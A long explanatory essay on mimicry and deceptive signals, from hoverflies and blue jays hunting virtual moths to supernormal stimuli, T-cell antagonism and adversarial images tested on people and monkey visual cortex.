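An older explanation is that birds do not notice the flaws people see in hoverflies' imitation of wasps. It draws on a 1993 experiment in which Dittrich and colleagues used photographs to train pigeons, feeding some for pecking at wasps and others for pecking at ordinary flies. The researchers then showed the pigeons 11 species of hoverfly and counted the pecks. The pigeons treated some species as more wasp-like than people did.

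In *The key mimetic features of hoverflies through avian eyes*, Bain, Rashed and colleagues (2007) tried to work out which features the pigeons had used. They took 17 measurements from each photograph, including antenna length, head width, the number of stripes, and the average and spread of the red, green and blue values on the abdomen. They trained a small neural network on these measurements to separate wasps from ordinary flies, then applied it to the hoverflies. For each image, the network estimated the probability that the insect was a wasp, and a second function converted this into a predicted rate of pecking.

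A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best solutions found so far, chose the features, the network's structure and the settings of the conversion function. It rewarded predictions close to the pigeons' real peck rates and charged a penalty for each feature used. The results matched the peck rates closely, with R² values of 0.93 for pigeons trained to peck at wasps and 0.89 for those trained to peck at flies. (An R² of 1 would be a perfect match.)

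These figures measure how well the algorithm matched data it had been fitted to. In a harder test, Bain and colleagues left out one group of insects at a time and predicted the pecks for that group. R² fell to 0.30, or to 0.56 if they excluded *Helophilus pendulus*, for which they had only one photograph. The network is therefore a rough guide to the pigeons' decisions.

The features that mattered depended on which insects the pigeons were rewarded for finding. For pigeons trained to find wasps, the algorithm mostly kept the number of stripes and colored patches, their color, and the contrast of the markings. For those trained to find flies, it more often kept antenna length, head width and the shape of the waist. Bain and colleagues suggest that animals learn to associate food with the presence of a feature more easily than with its absence.

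The network rated another hoverfly, *Episyrphus balteatus*, a better wasp mimic than any of the original 11 species. It looks like a poor mimic to people, but pigeons had judged it wasp-like in another part of the 1993 work. Its antennae are plainly those of a fly, but its colors and markings outweighed them in the network's rating. Fly-like antennae could persist in mimics because predators make little use of them to tell flies from wasps.

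The great tits' choices rule out a simple version of this explanation, that birds can't see the differences. The birds' training helps reconcile the two experiments. The pigeons had practiced only on wasps and ordinary flies before they met a hoverfly, so their pecks indicate how birds treat a kind of insect that was not in their training. The tits had spent weeks finding food under mimics, and their choices indicate what birds can learn with practice. Bain and colleagues mention a similar result for neural networks, which were far better at classifying hoverflies as flies when their training had included hoverflies.

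Even a practiced bird may weigh some features more than others. Taylor and colleagues tested this with newly hatched chickens, using printed insects in which shape, color, pattern and size varied separately. Thirty chicks learned that a fly meant a mealworm and a wasp meant an empty dish, then saw new combinations one at a time. They opened every dish, but took a median of 1.28 seconds to attack a wasp and 0.86 seconds to attack a fly. Color had the clearest effect on how long they hesitated. Size also seemed to matter, although the insects differed by at most two millimeters in length. Pattern and shape had weaker effects, so selection by birds may not correct flaws in those traits.

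This ranking may not apply to other recognizers. Drongos identify foreign eggs by pattern rather than color, probably because cuckoo eggs already match the color of their own so well. Taylor and colleagues note that, more generally, predators may turn to another trait once a mimic has copied the most noticeable one.

People usually judge mimicry from above, as in a museum drawer, but a bird or spider may see the insect from the side or from below. Baker, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *How does viewing angle affect the perceived accuracy of Batesian mimicry*, showed 146 people online photographs taken from nine angles and asked whether each insect was a wasp or a bee. The honeybee mimic *Eristalis tenax* fooled them 20 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the angle. For its relative *Eristalis pertinax*, the angle made little difference. Viewing angle may therefore explain some apparent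 imperfections, but not imperfect mimicry in general.

### Too little time to look closely

A wild bird hunting live insects rarely has as much time as the great tits had. Chittka and Osorio argue that a longer look makes a decision more accurate but gives the prey time to escape. They propose an experiment with three kinds of prey: red ones that taste bad, edible orange ones that look similar to the red, and edible blue ones. A bird with plenty of time should eat both the orange and the blue, but a hurried bird might do better to eat only the blue, even though this halves its intake. The orange prey would then gain nothing from becoming redder.

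Chittka and Osorio had no data from birds on this trade-off between speed and accuracy. The chicks' hesitation is suggestive, since Taylor and colleagues note that a fraction of a second can decide whether an insect escapes. But the chicks hesitated longer when an insect's color was closer to the wasp's, so better mimics still had some advantage.

Predators may also save effort by learning a broad category instead of the appearance of each species. Pigeons that have learned to recognize one oak leaf also recognize many others, and still distinguish them from the leaves of other trees. A bird that has had bad experiences with two differently colored bumblebees might likewise avoid anything shaped like a bumblebee. Kikuchi, Dornhaus and colleagues (2019), in *Signal categorization by foraging animals depends on ecological diversity*, studied this with people acting as predators. Taylor and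 colleagues cite the study as evidence that predators generalize more broadly when they face more kinds of prey.

### More than one kind of wasp

Hoverflies live among several species of stinging insect. A fly that slightly resembles two of them might be safer than a fly that resembles only one of them to the same degree. Gilbert concluded in 2005 that only a theory based on several model species could explain all the facts about hoverflies. Twenty years later, he and other scientists tested the idea with printed insects.

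Taylor and colleagues used two black and yellow wasps that sting, the common wasp and the solitary wasp *Argogorytes mystaceus*. They printed forms between the two, as well as forms beyond each that exaggerated the differences. If the two wasps are 100 units apart, a form halfway between them and a form 50 percent beyond the common wasp are both 50 units from the common wasp, but the first is 50 units from the solitary wasp and the second is 150. If resembling two wasps gave extra protection, the halfway form should have been safer.

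Both wasps marked empty dishes at three feeders, and only the common wasp did at three others, for comparison. Over 5,987 presentations, mostly to great tits, forms were less protected the less they resembled the most similar wasp that marked empty dishes, and intermediate forms gained no extra protection.

A second wasp still reduced the differences in protection among the mimics, because more of them now closely resembled one wasp or the other. This could weaken selection for accurate mimicry of either species without favoring an intermediate form. The experiment did not test a case that the theory covers, in which some predators have learned to avoid one wasp and others a different one, because the same birds encountered both wasps at the two-wasp feeders.

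The tits behaved differently here from those in the first printed-insect experiment. They had learned to prefer the ordinary fly, but after the mimics appeared this preference weakened for about ten days and then leveled off. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the birds found the new forms so hard to tell apart that they tried less hard. Choosing an empty dish wasted little effort, so careful inspection might have taken more effort than it saved. If this is right, a recognizer can become less selective without losing any of its ability to tell things apart.

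### Mantises and spiders

Invertebrates also eat hoverflies, and a copy that fails against a great tit may work against a predator with poorer eyesight. Taylor and colleagues tested praying mantises, jumping spiders and crab spiders with the series that ran from the ordinary fly to the common wasp. They taught these predators to fear the wasp by prodding them with a replica on a rod. They timed the mantises' attacks, but the spiders seldom attacked, so the researchers counted movements such as approaching the insect.

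Mantises treated the 50 percent wasp-like form much like the wasp itself. Crab spiders seemed to do the same, but the results were less clear because each spider saw only one insect. Jumping spiders, which have sharp vision, gave an insect the full protection of a wasp only when it was 75 percent wasp-like.

The comparison with great tits is imperfect because prodding is a punishment, whereas the tits merely found an empty dish. Under the attack rule, an animal that risks greater harm should avoid poorer copies even if its eyesight is just as good. The differences among the invertebrates are better evidence that the predator itself matters, since all three received the same kind of punishment, though the crab spiders had a shorter training. Taylor and colleagues point out that mantises have limited color vision compared with jumping spiders, but that the animals might also differ in their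 willingness to take risks.

Predation mainly by mantises would put little selection pressure on a fly to become more than half wasp-like, while predation by great tits would favor a closer resemblance. The outcome in any one place depends on which predators kill the most flies, and Baker and colleagues note that remarkably little is known about the true predators of hoverflies.

Different predators can also favor opposite traits in a mimic. Kikuchi and Pfennig describe spiders that imitate ants. Most predators avoid ants, but some prefer to eat them, and a very good ant mimic seems to escape more slowly from these specialists. An imperfect mimic may then do better than a perfect one. Taylor and colleagues found no such advantage in their experiments, in which closer mimics were generally at least as safe.

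### Why wasps keep their stripes

If hoverflies harm wasps by teaching birds that stripes can mean food, selection might favor wasps that look different. Hoverflies would then be imperfect mimics because they were always copying a pattern that wasps were already evolving away from, much like the chase between prinias and cuckoo finches.

Rarity protects a prinia's eggs, but birds are more likely to attack a wasp with a new pattern because they have not learned to avoid it. Gilbert also argues that selection is always stronger on the mimic than on the model, so the mimic catches up and the chase ends. Kikuchi and Pfennig mention one experiment in which computer-generated prey did evolve away from their mimics while people hunted them, but the gap stayed small. They knew of no adequate demonstration of this in nature.

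That makes a balance more plausible for hoverflies than an endless arms race. Birds would go on refusing some edible flies because checking them is slow or risky, and a better disguise would benefit hoverflies too little to outweigh its drawbacks. This depends on how much a sting harms a wild bird. Taylor and colleagues point out that a wasp is also food, so it is uncertain whether attacking one helps or harms a bird on average.

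Population sizes can fluctuate even when evolution is in balance. Sun and Ke (2026), in *Predator decision‐making shapes the dynamics and stability of mimicry systems*, modeled population changes mathematically, with predators that use signal detection and choose the diet with the best return. They then added the assumption that how similar two prey look to a predator depends partly on how common each is. In the model, intermediate resemblance made the populations more stable and the mimics more abundant. The added assumption increased stability further because predators attacked poor mimics less.

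The attack rule suggests one reason that very accurate mimics might be disruptive. A predator can't attack exact copies while sparing the wasps, so once the copies become too common, it should start attacking both. If the mimics are cruder, it can attack them and leave most of the wasps alone. In Sun and Ke's model, highly similar harmless mimics did destabilize the system, but defended species that shared the same warning pattern could offset this.

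Their result helps explain how imperfect mimics can persist once they exist. It does not show that evolution will keep them imperfect, because a fly with a slightly better disguise than its neighbors may still leave more offspring, even if the population becomes less stable as the fly's descendants spread.

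## Blue jays hunting computer-generated moths

Underwing moths spend the day resting on tree trunks, where their patterned forewings hide them against the bark. Roughly 45 percent of North American underwings come in more than one form, and some species have as many as nine, according to *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey* (Bond and Kamil, 2002). One might expect the best-hidden form of each species to replace all the others, because the bark that moths copy does not evolve away from them as prinia eggs seem to evolve away from cuckoo finch eggs. Alan Bond and Alan Kamil, of the University of Nebraska, tested whether the birds that eat such moths keep the rarer forms from dying out.

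### A hunt on a computer screen

Blue jays hunt underwing moths in the wild. In the 1970s Kamil and a colleague began testing captive jays with photographs of tree trunks, half of which showed a moth. A jay that pecked at a moth got a piece of mealworm, and one that pecked at an empty trunk had to wait 30 seconds for the next picture. A jay that found nothing could peck a separate key to move on. Kamil and Bond (2001) point out in *The Evolution of Virtual Ecology* that a jay that missed a moth and moved on got no sign of its mistake, and neither does a wild predator.

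Bond and Kamil later replaced the photographs with digital moths, gray triangles about 6 millimeters high that a computer placed at random on a grainy background. In an experiment they published in 1998, six jays hunted a population of 240 moths, 80 of each of three forms. The computer removed every moth the jays found, and the rest bred asexually until there were 240 again. The jays hunted this new generation the next day.

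Whatever numbers the researchers started with, each of the three forms soon approached its own characteristic level, and the form that was hardest to find was the most common. Several times the researchers reduced the most common form and added to a scarcer one, and each time the population returned to those levels. Of the four possible outcomes of an arms race, this is closest to a balance, although the forms could not change their appearance.

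The researchers then introduced new forms in small numbers. One multiplied until the jays began to search for it in earnest, then declined to about the level of two of the original forms. Another was so well hidden that only two of the six jays learned to find it, even after 50 generations. It quickly took over, and the other forms would have died out if the researchers had not kept at least five moths of each in every generation.

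### How search images protect rare forms

The numbers kept returning to the same levels because the jays found more of any form that became more common. This is apostatic selection, or negative frequency-dependent selection by predators. Bond and Kamil attribute it to search images. The biologist L. Tinbergen proposed the idea in 1960, after recording which insects birds in pine woods brought to their nestlings. The birds took fewer of the scarce insects and more of the common ones than chance would predict. Tinbergen thought that after finding several insects of one kind, a bird temporarily concentrates on its features and becomes worse at noticing other kinds.

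A search image involves attention as well as knowledge of what food looks like. In the interview *Revisiting Bond and Kamil 2002* (Sridhar, 2020), Bond recalls that biologists used to explain apostatic selection as a cycle of learning a prey's appearance, forgetting it and learning it again. He thought this made no sense, because animals do not forget their food that quickly, and reasoned that the jays had to be shifting their attention among forms they already knew.

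Bond and Kamil (1999), in *Searching image in blue jays*, tested both parts of Tinbergen's idea on six jays. In some blocks of 16 screens, the eight moths were all of one form, while in others three forms appeared in random order. The jays' accuracy rose by an average of 19.8 percent over a run of one form, compared with 4.3 percent over a mixed block. Bond and Kamil then tested the birds on a single form and found that, after a run, they were better at finding the form they had just seen. They were worse than usual at finding a different form, but only if it was harder to see than the one in the run.

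A simplified calculation shows how this helps rare forms. Suppose that two equally well-hidden forms, A and B, live together, and that A makes up a share q of the population. A jay finds a moth with probability h if its last find was of the same form, and with a lower probability l if it was not. If the chance that the last find was an A is about q, the jay finds an A moth with probability

l + q(h − l)

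and a B moth with probability

l + (1 − q)(h − l).

Let h = 0.85, l = 0.65 and q = 0.8. The jay finds 81 percent of the A moths and 69 percent of the B moths, so 19 percent of A and 31 percent of B survive. If all survivors breed equally, A falls from 80 percent of the population to 71 percent in one generation and keeps falling until the two forms are equally common.

Now suppose that A is better hidden, so that the jay's chance of finding it is lower by g in both cases. The jay finds the two forms equally often when

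q = 1/2 + g / (2(h − l)).

If g is 0.1, A settles at 75 percent. If g is 0.2 or more, the formula gives a share of 100 percent or higher, so A takes over. The search image can therefore make up for a modest difference in camouflage but not a large one. This matches the 1998 experiment, in which a slightly better-hidden form settled at a higher level and an extremely well-hidden one drove out the rest.

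Real jays usually need several finds in a row before they improve much, which further protects rare forms. If A makes up 80 percent of the moths, three moths in a row have a 51 percent chance of all being A and less than a 1 percent chance of all being B. Kamil and Bond (2006), in *Selective Attention, Priming, and Foraging Behavior*, use this to explain a puzzling result from a beach experiment, in which Croze trained carrion crows to look for food under painted shells that matched the sand and stones. The crows found more shells on days when all were one color than on days with three colors. Croze expected them to take shells of one color in runs on the mixed days, but they did not. With three colors scattered at random, the crows may rarely have come across enough of one color in a row to form a search image.

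Wild blue jays also attack whatever has recently been common. *Frequency-dependent selection by wild birds promotes polymorphism in model salamanders* reports an experiment in which jays took peanuts from artificial salamanders. After six days in which 45 of the 50 salamanders had no stripe, the jays were offered 25 of each form and attacked 16 unstriped and 6 striped ones. After six days in which 45 had stripes, they attacked 19 striped and 11 unstriped ones. The reversal rules out a fixed preference for either form, but it could reflect either a habit of choosing familiar food or an improved ability to spot it. Only about five jays took part.

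### Did the jays only look for longer?

Tim Guilford and Marian Dawkins proposed a simpler explanation in 1987. A bird can find conspicuous food while searching quickly, but it does better to slow down when food is well hidden. A jay that has just found several well-hidden moths might therefore search more slowly and find more of them, without paying special attention to any one form. If so, it should also get better at finding other equally well-hidden forms, and a rare form would gain no protection from being different.

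In 2006 Kamil and Bond called this argument "wholly without merit". Several experiments had found that runs of one target improved detection even when search speed did not change, and two others had found separate effects of search speed and search images. They mainly objected that adjusting search speed does not lead a predator to take a disproportionate share of the common prey, the behavior that stabilizes prey numbers.

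Bond and Kamil's 1999 results do not rule out the rival explanation that easy finds made the jays give up sooner. The jays did worse on a new form only when it was harder to find than the moths in the run before it, which fits this explanation. The explanation also predicts that the jays would reject an empty screen faster after a run, but their rejection time rose by about 5 percent after five or more finds of one form. However, rejection time is a poor measure of when they stopped looking, because they seemed to dislike pecking the key that ended a search without food. They took an average of 21.9 seconds to reject an empty screen correctly, compared with 7.9 seconds to find a moth. Bond and Kamil concluded that they had no feasible way to test the explanation.

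This doubt matters less than it may seem, because rare forms are safer in the calculation above as long as h is greater than l. A run of one form could create that difference just by making the jay better at finding that form, without making it worse at finding others.

Another suggestion was that runs of one form help because a jay soon sees that form again and has less time to forget it. In a test at the Nebraska laboratory, Cink inserted pauses of up to 60 seconds between the eighth and ninth moths of a run. The jays did not become less accurate after the longer pauses.

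### Moths that could evolve

In their 2002 experiment, Bond and Kamil gave each moth a genome, a string of 117 bytes that specified 18 overlapping wing patches and the wings' overall brightness and contrast. Each offspring combined the strings of two parents, with occasional random mutations. Four jays searched for 200 moths a day, and each moth appeared once, to one jay. Moths that the jays overlooked were 2.5 times as likely to become parents as the average moth that the jays found. Among the moths found, those that took longest to find had a small advantage. The researchers bred three separate lineages from the same ancestors, one after another, for 100 generations each.

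Mutation and chance can make a population more varied without any predator, so Bond and Kamil compared the results with two kinds of simulated control, each with 200 lineages. In one, every moth had the same chance of breeding. In the other, a formula replaced the jays. It favored well-hidden moths about as strongly as the jays had, but did not account for how common a moth's pattern was.

The formula also copied the jays' tendency to find well-hidden moths faster and more accurately when the rest of the population was well hidden too. The jays presumably did so because they searched more carefully. The formula-bred moths therefore show what happens when predators adjust how carefully they search but do not form search images. If careful searching alone explained the variety among the moths the jays hunted, the formula-bred moths should have become just as varied.

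The hunted moths started at 0.27 on Bond and Kamil's index of variation and averaged 0.53 over the last five generations. All three lineages ended up more varied than the formula-bred controls. The jays also missed more of the best-hidden moths when these looked unlike the last moth they had found, but this difference had no clear effect when the moths were easier to see. Both results support the idea that the jays use a search image.

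The evidence that the jays created more variety than mutation alone is weaker. Only two of the three lineages became more varied than the moths that bred at random. In both, variation jumped, apparently because a mutation affecting overall brightness or contrast spread through the population. Three lineages are too few to show how often that would happen.

The moths also became harder to find. An index that compares the shades of gray in a moth with those in the background rose from 0.47 to 0.60. All three lineages were better hidden than the randomly bred moths, but not as well hidden as the formula-bred ones. A moth with an unusual pattern could escape the jays without closely matching the background, so selection for rarity seems to have slowed the improvement in camouflage.

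### Whether the contest settled

The jays' average accuracy stayed almost constant within each lineage even though the moths became harder to see, so the birds must have become more skilled or more careful. As with the ever-faster predators and prey in McLean and colleagues' simulations, both sides changed while the error rate stayed steady.

Accuracy also rose and fell around its average about every ten generations. Bond and Kamil had seen similar swings in the 1998 experiment, where the swings matched the rise and fall of particular forms. In 2002 they suspected the same cause: the jays concentrated on common features, moths with those features became scarce, and the jays switched to others. This suggests recurring cycles, but the moths now varied too continuously to sort into types and count, so the researchers could not show that old patterns came back. Without that evidence, it is hard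 to tell whether the moths were returning to old patterns or continually evolving new ones.

The evolving moths never settled into a few distinct forms like those of real underwings. Bond told Sridhar that the final population was not stable in the way such species are, because mixing the parents' genes kept producing conspicuous new patterns. When he and Kamil mixed dark and light backgrounds in a later experiment, the moths became more varied and tended to separate into dark and light ones, but many remained in between. Letting the moths inherit a preference for matching backgrounds, or for mates that looked like themselves, did not produce distinct forms either. Bond concluded that predators can maintain distinct forms, but that a species first needs a genetic mechanism to keep them from blending.

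Variety may help the whole prey population as well as its rarer members. Karpestam, Merilaita and Forsman (2016), in *Colour Polymorphism Protects Prey Individuals and Populations Against Predation*, found that predators perform worse when prey come in several forms. They suggest that search images may have evolved to cope with varied prey. This reverses the usual explanation, in which search images cause the variety.

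The jays could learn but not evolve. A jay that hunted badly got less food but did not die, and no jay passed sharper eyesight on to offspring. The same four birds hunted all three lineages, and they became more accurate from one lineage to the next even though each lineage started from the same ancestral moths. They had apparently kept some of their skill, despite spending the 30 days between lineages practicing on those ancestors. The computer kept the moth population at 200, so the jays could not wipe it out.

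Camouflage seems to evolve less reliably outside the laboratory. *Adapting genetic algorithms for artificial evolution of visual patterns* describes an attempt to breed artificial prey that free-flying wild birds attacked. The patterns improved on several measures of camouflage, but the trends were weak and differed between runs. When human volunteers searched for similar targets on a screen, some populations became harder to find and others easier. The range of colors available to the first generation may partly explain these mixed results.

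### When the predator is a neural network

Bond told Sridhar that if he repeated the work, he would simulate the birds as well as the moths, using a "robojay". Craig Reynolds, an independent researcher, has built something similar. In his first version, from 2011, a person played the predator. The player looked at ten patterned disks on a photograph and clicked on the five that stood out most, and the program replaced them with offspring of the other five. After about 2,000 rounds, Reynolds had a population of camouflaged disks.

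*Coevolution of Camouflage* (Reynolds, 2023) replaces the player with 40 neural networks, which hunt a population of 400 disks. In each round, the program picks three disks at random and places them on part of a photograph, such as one of gravel or fallen leaves. Three of the networks then each predict the location of the most conspicuous disk. If the best prediction lands inside a disk, the program replaces that disk with an offspring of the other two. If all three networks miss, every disk survives.

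The network with the worst guess starves if it missed every disk in the current round and has succeeded in fewer than 40 percent of its last 20 hunts. An offspring of other networks then replaces it. The 40 percent threshold is demanding because, in Reynolds's published examples, each disk is a fifth as wide as the image, so three disks cover about 9 percent of it and a random guess would succeed about one time in eleven.

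The networks start with some training in spotting conspicuous objects. They keep learning during their lives, so they adapt to both the photographs and the disks that have evolved on them. Unlike the jays, they also evolve. Reynolds reports that both sides tend to improve: the disks blend in better, and the networks change from general hunters into specialists on the disks and backgrounds they encounter. Individual networks tend to die eventually, probably because the camouflage becomes too good for them or because other networks hunt better.

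Reynolds also mentions CamoGAN, a program that designs camouflage with a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that evade detection by another, which learns to detect them. CamoGAN's patterns hid artificial prey increasingly well, and better than two established camouflage techniques did. Outperforming a fixed technique shows that a pattern is good camouflage, but not that the two networks have reached a stable endpoint.

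Both sides improve in Reynolds's simulation, which looks like the early part of an escalation. The escalation cannot end in extinction, because the program immediately replaces every disk that a network eats and every network that starves. The photographs stay the same, which limits how closely a disk can match them. Disks near that limit would gain little from a better match, but they could still gain by looking different from the disks that the networks had learned to find.

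## Animal and human perception tested with optimized deceptions

The small pixel changes that fool image classifiers rarely fool people, so many researchers treat human vision as proof that a robust recognizer is possible. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) explains why it matters whether they are right. If the brain resists such attacks, engineers could look for the mechanism and copy it. If it doesn't, they might do better to design systems that stay secure even when a recognizer inside them fails.

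A cuckoo's egg fools a host because it looks like the host's own egg, but an adversarial example doesn't have to look like anything in particular. It exploits how a recognizer responds to inputs unlike those that shaped the recognizer. Biologists knew that animals make similar errors long before anyone attacked a neural network.

### Signals stronger than the real thing

In the mid-twentieth century Niko Tinbergen, brother of the L. Tinbergen who proposed search images, studied animals that preferred an artificial object to the natural one. Herring gull chicks beg by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill, but they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands. Oystercatchers tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli.

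Learning can produce this kind of preference. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus and ignore another may respond most strongly to a third that differs from the ignored one even more than the first does. *Endless forms of sexual selection* calls this peak shift and describes open-ended preferences, which keep getting stronger as the stimulus becomes more extreme.

A linear recognizer, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results, shows how this can happen. Suppose a female bird has to tell males of her own species, with 6-centimeter tails and 2-centimeter crests, from another species with 4-centimeter tails and 3-centimeter crests. She could use the score

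s = 2 · tail − crest − 7.5

and accept any male that scores above zero. Her own males score 2.5 and the others −2.5, so she makes no mistakes. But a male with an 8-centimeter tail and no crest would score 8.5, more than three times as much as a normal male. No such male has ever existed, so neither learning nor selection has had a reason to lower his score.

Males can evolve to exploit this. Each extra centimeter of tail adds 2 to the score. If a tail of length L carries a penalty of (L − 6)²/2 in the same units, growing it longer increases the net benefit as long as L − 6 is less than 2, so tails lengthen until they reach 8 centimeters. If mating with these males harms the females, selection should then favor females with different weights.

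In *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses* (1993), Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak found the same effect in small neural networks. They selected networks that could recognize a simple picture of a long-tailed bird and reject other pictures. These networks responded even more strongly to some new pictures. Enquist and Arak called these responses hidden preferences. When the pictures could evolve too, they became exaggerated, even though exaggeration was penalized.

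*The evolution of signal form* (Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2002) compared networks that inherited their ability to recognize a signal with networks that learned it afresh. In both cases, biases in the networks could drive the evolution of costly, exaggerated signals, so learning does not necessarily eliminate hidden preferences. Which kind of recognition led to more exaggeration depended on circumstances, including the cost of the signal.

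Other evidence suggests that such biases may be weak or avoidable. In *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model*, Fuller (2009) selected simulated networks for preferring food of a certain color. The networks also came to prefer mates of that color, but the effect was small and inconsistent, and it disappeared when selection acted on both preferences. *Humans are not fooled by size illusions in attractiveness judgements* found that whether people see an illusion depends on the kind of judgment they make. If receivers can suppress an illusion when it matters, selection should favor those that do.

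### Frogs and their ancestors' calls

In *Vestigial preference functions in neural networks and túngara frogs* (2001), Steven Phelps, Michael Ryan and Stanley Rand compared the hidden preferences of neural networks with those of female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls. The researchers gave networks different evolutionary histories before selecting them to recognize the modern call. Networks whose history followed the frog's ancestry were biased toward calls like those of its ancestors. When the researchers played synthetic calls to real females, the females also strongly favored sounds resembling the call of a recent ancestor.

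The ancestral calls are reconstructions, but the result suggests that animals, like artificial networks, can have hidden preferences, and that these can be left over from earlier signals. If so, a deceiver could succeed by reviving an old signal as well as by inventing a new one.

A recognizer that keeps evolving can correct its errors, but it can also lose abilities that stop being useful. In *Coevolution of exploiter specialization and victim mimicry can be cyclic and saltational*, Norrström, Getz and Holmgren (2007) simulated predators, or "exploiters", each with a small neural network for choosing victims. A victim's signal was a point in a square. Undefended victims evolved toward the signal of a well-defended model species, which evolved away from them until it reached the edge of the square or got trapped between mimics. The mimics then caught up. Once the two looked identical, the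 ability to discriminate no longer helped the predators, and mutations destroyed it. Eventually the model species escaped by chance to a new signal, the predators evolved the ability again, and the cycle restarted.

This recurring cycle depends on the limits of the square. Norrström and colleagues point out that a signal with more dimensions gives the model species more room to escape.

### Molecules that silence immune cells

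T cells, which help the body fight infection, also have to recognize things. They test molecules called ligands that bind to receptors on their surface. Foreign ligands tend to stay bound longer than the body's own. A T cell must respond to a few long-binding ligands and ignore many short-binding ones, but it can't time each one separately. Some short-binding ligands, called antagonists, stop the cell from responding to foreign ligands it would otherwise have detected.

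Rademaker, Bengio and François (2019), in *Attack and Defense in Cellular Decision-Making*, showed that antagonism corresponds mathematically to an attack on a classifier. In their model, the cell responds when the quantity

T = Σ kᵢτᵢᴺ / Σ kᵢτᵢᵐ

exceeds a threshold. Here τᵢ is how long the ligand on receptor i stays bound, kᵢ is the rate at which it binds, and N and m depend on the cell's chemistry. With N = 1 and m = 0, T is simply the average binding time.

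Suppose 100 receptors hold foreign ligands with k = 1 and τ = 1, so T is 1, and another 10,000 receptors are empty. The attack changes every k and τ by at most 0.01 in whichever direction lowers T. It shortens the foreign ligands' binding time to 0.99 and puts a very weak ligand, with k and τ both 0.01, on each empty receptor. The new value is

T = (99 + 1) / (100 + 100) = 0.5.

A change of 0.01 has halved the response because the attack made it in 10,000 places at once.

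Rademaker and colleagues compare this with a classifier that averages many weak clues, an example from Tsipras and colleagues. Suppose it uses 10,000 clues, each averaging 0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. One clue alone identifies the animal about 51 percent of the time, but the average of all of them does so 99.9 percent of the time. An attacker who lowers every clue by 0.06 changes the typical cat's score from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier then mislabels 99.9 percent of the altered cats. Raising every clue by 0.03 instead would create a supernormal cat that typically scores higher than all but about one in 740 real cats.

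T cells have a partial defense called kinetic proofreading. A bound ligand must stay in place through several chemical steps before it counts toward the cell's response, which greatly reduces the influence of ligands that bind only briefly. With N = 2 and m = 1, the same attack lowers T only from 1 to 0.98.

Rademaker and colleagues adapted this idea to a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Before an image reaches the network, a filter replaces each pixel value x, from 0 for black to 1 for white, with x⁵/(x⁵ + 0.5⁵). A faint gray of 0.2 becomes 0.01, so the filter removes most of an attack that relies on faint changes to a black background. But it makes small changes near the middle of the scale about 2.5 times larger. That matters little for digits, which are mostly black or white, but could be a serious weakness for photographs.

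The filter also allowed attacks that change a few pixels a lot. The resulting digits often looked ambiguous to people too. Similarly, the strongest antagonists of T cells bind for almost long enough to count as foreign. With these defenses, the recognizer's remaining errors are harder to find and involve inputs that are closer to truly ambiguous.

### Showing adversarial images to people

No one can read the connection strengths of a human brain, so Elsayed and colleagues relied on transfer, in which an image that fools several networks often fools others the attacker has never seen. They optimized each image against ten networks at once and gave the networks an extra layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 steps out of 255, four times the common limit.

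Thirty-eight people viewed pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each. Flashing patterns followed each picture to interrupt further processing, and the viewer chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". Some cat pictures had changes that made networks classify them as dogs. Others had the same changes turned upside down, which kept the changes' size and texture but had almost no effect on the networks.

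People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on the upside-down controls. Accuracy was lower for 22 of 35 people shown cats and dogs, 16 of 24 shown spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 shown broccoli and cabbage. In another test, neither label was correct, so people might have to call an airplane a cat or a dog. They chose the label that the attack favored more often than chance. People with unlimited time generally identified the pictures correctly.

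In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported that errors on briefly shown pictures rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. This is probably the same data rather than a replication, since the participant numbers are identical. Their later experiments used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps, and let people look for as long as they liked.

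In one of these, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph, one pushed toward, say, "cat" and the other toward "truck". They chose which looked more like a cat on some trials and which looked more like a truck on others. With changes of only two steps, people chose the version the attack predicted 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A network that the attack had not targeted chose that version 85.3 percent of the time.

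Someone who says that one picture of an omelet is slightly more catlike than another still knows that both show omelets, so the 52 percent is not an error rate. When people classified single images, they made few mistakes, even with changes of 16 steps. The experiment shows that people and networks share some sensitivity to these patterns, but that the patterns affect people far less.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often work out how a machine has misread an image. Veerabadran and colleagues note that the strength of this agreement between people and machines is disputed. However strong it is, people who recognize a machine's mistake do not necessarily make the same mistake themselves.

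People also recognize some visibly damaged images better than networks do. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covered photographs with geometric patterns. At the highest opacity, even the best networks missed about 13 percent of the images that people identified. But nobody had optimized those patterns to fool people.

### Recordings from a monkey's visual cortex

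Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, attacked parts of a brain more directly. In a six-day experiment, they recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage in visual recognition, while it looked at ordinary and altered photographs. They trained a network to predict the recordings, used it to compute new attacks, and showed the resulting images to the monkey the next day.

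Guo and colleagues measured the size of a change by squaring the change to every pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a size of 1.73. People trying to detect changes of size 1 were right 51 percent of the time, about chance level, yet these changes altered the activity of the monkey's neurons.

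Units in a standard image network were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neural sites. But units in networks that had undergone adversarial training, or training on attacks generated against the network itself, were slightly less sensitive than the sites. With changes of size 10, photographs of things that a site normally responded to weakly drove it to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the kind of photograph that normally drove it most strongly. The altered photographs were supernormal stimuli for these sites, although they usually did not look like the objects that the sites normally responded to most.

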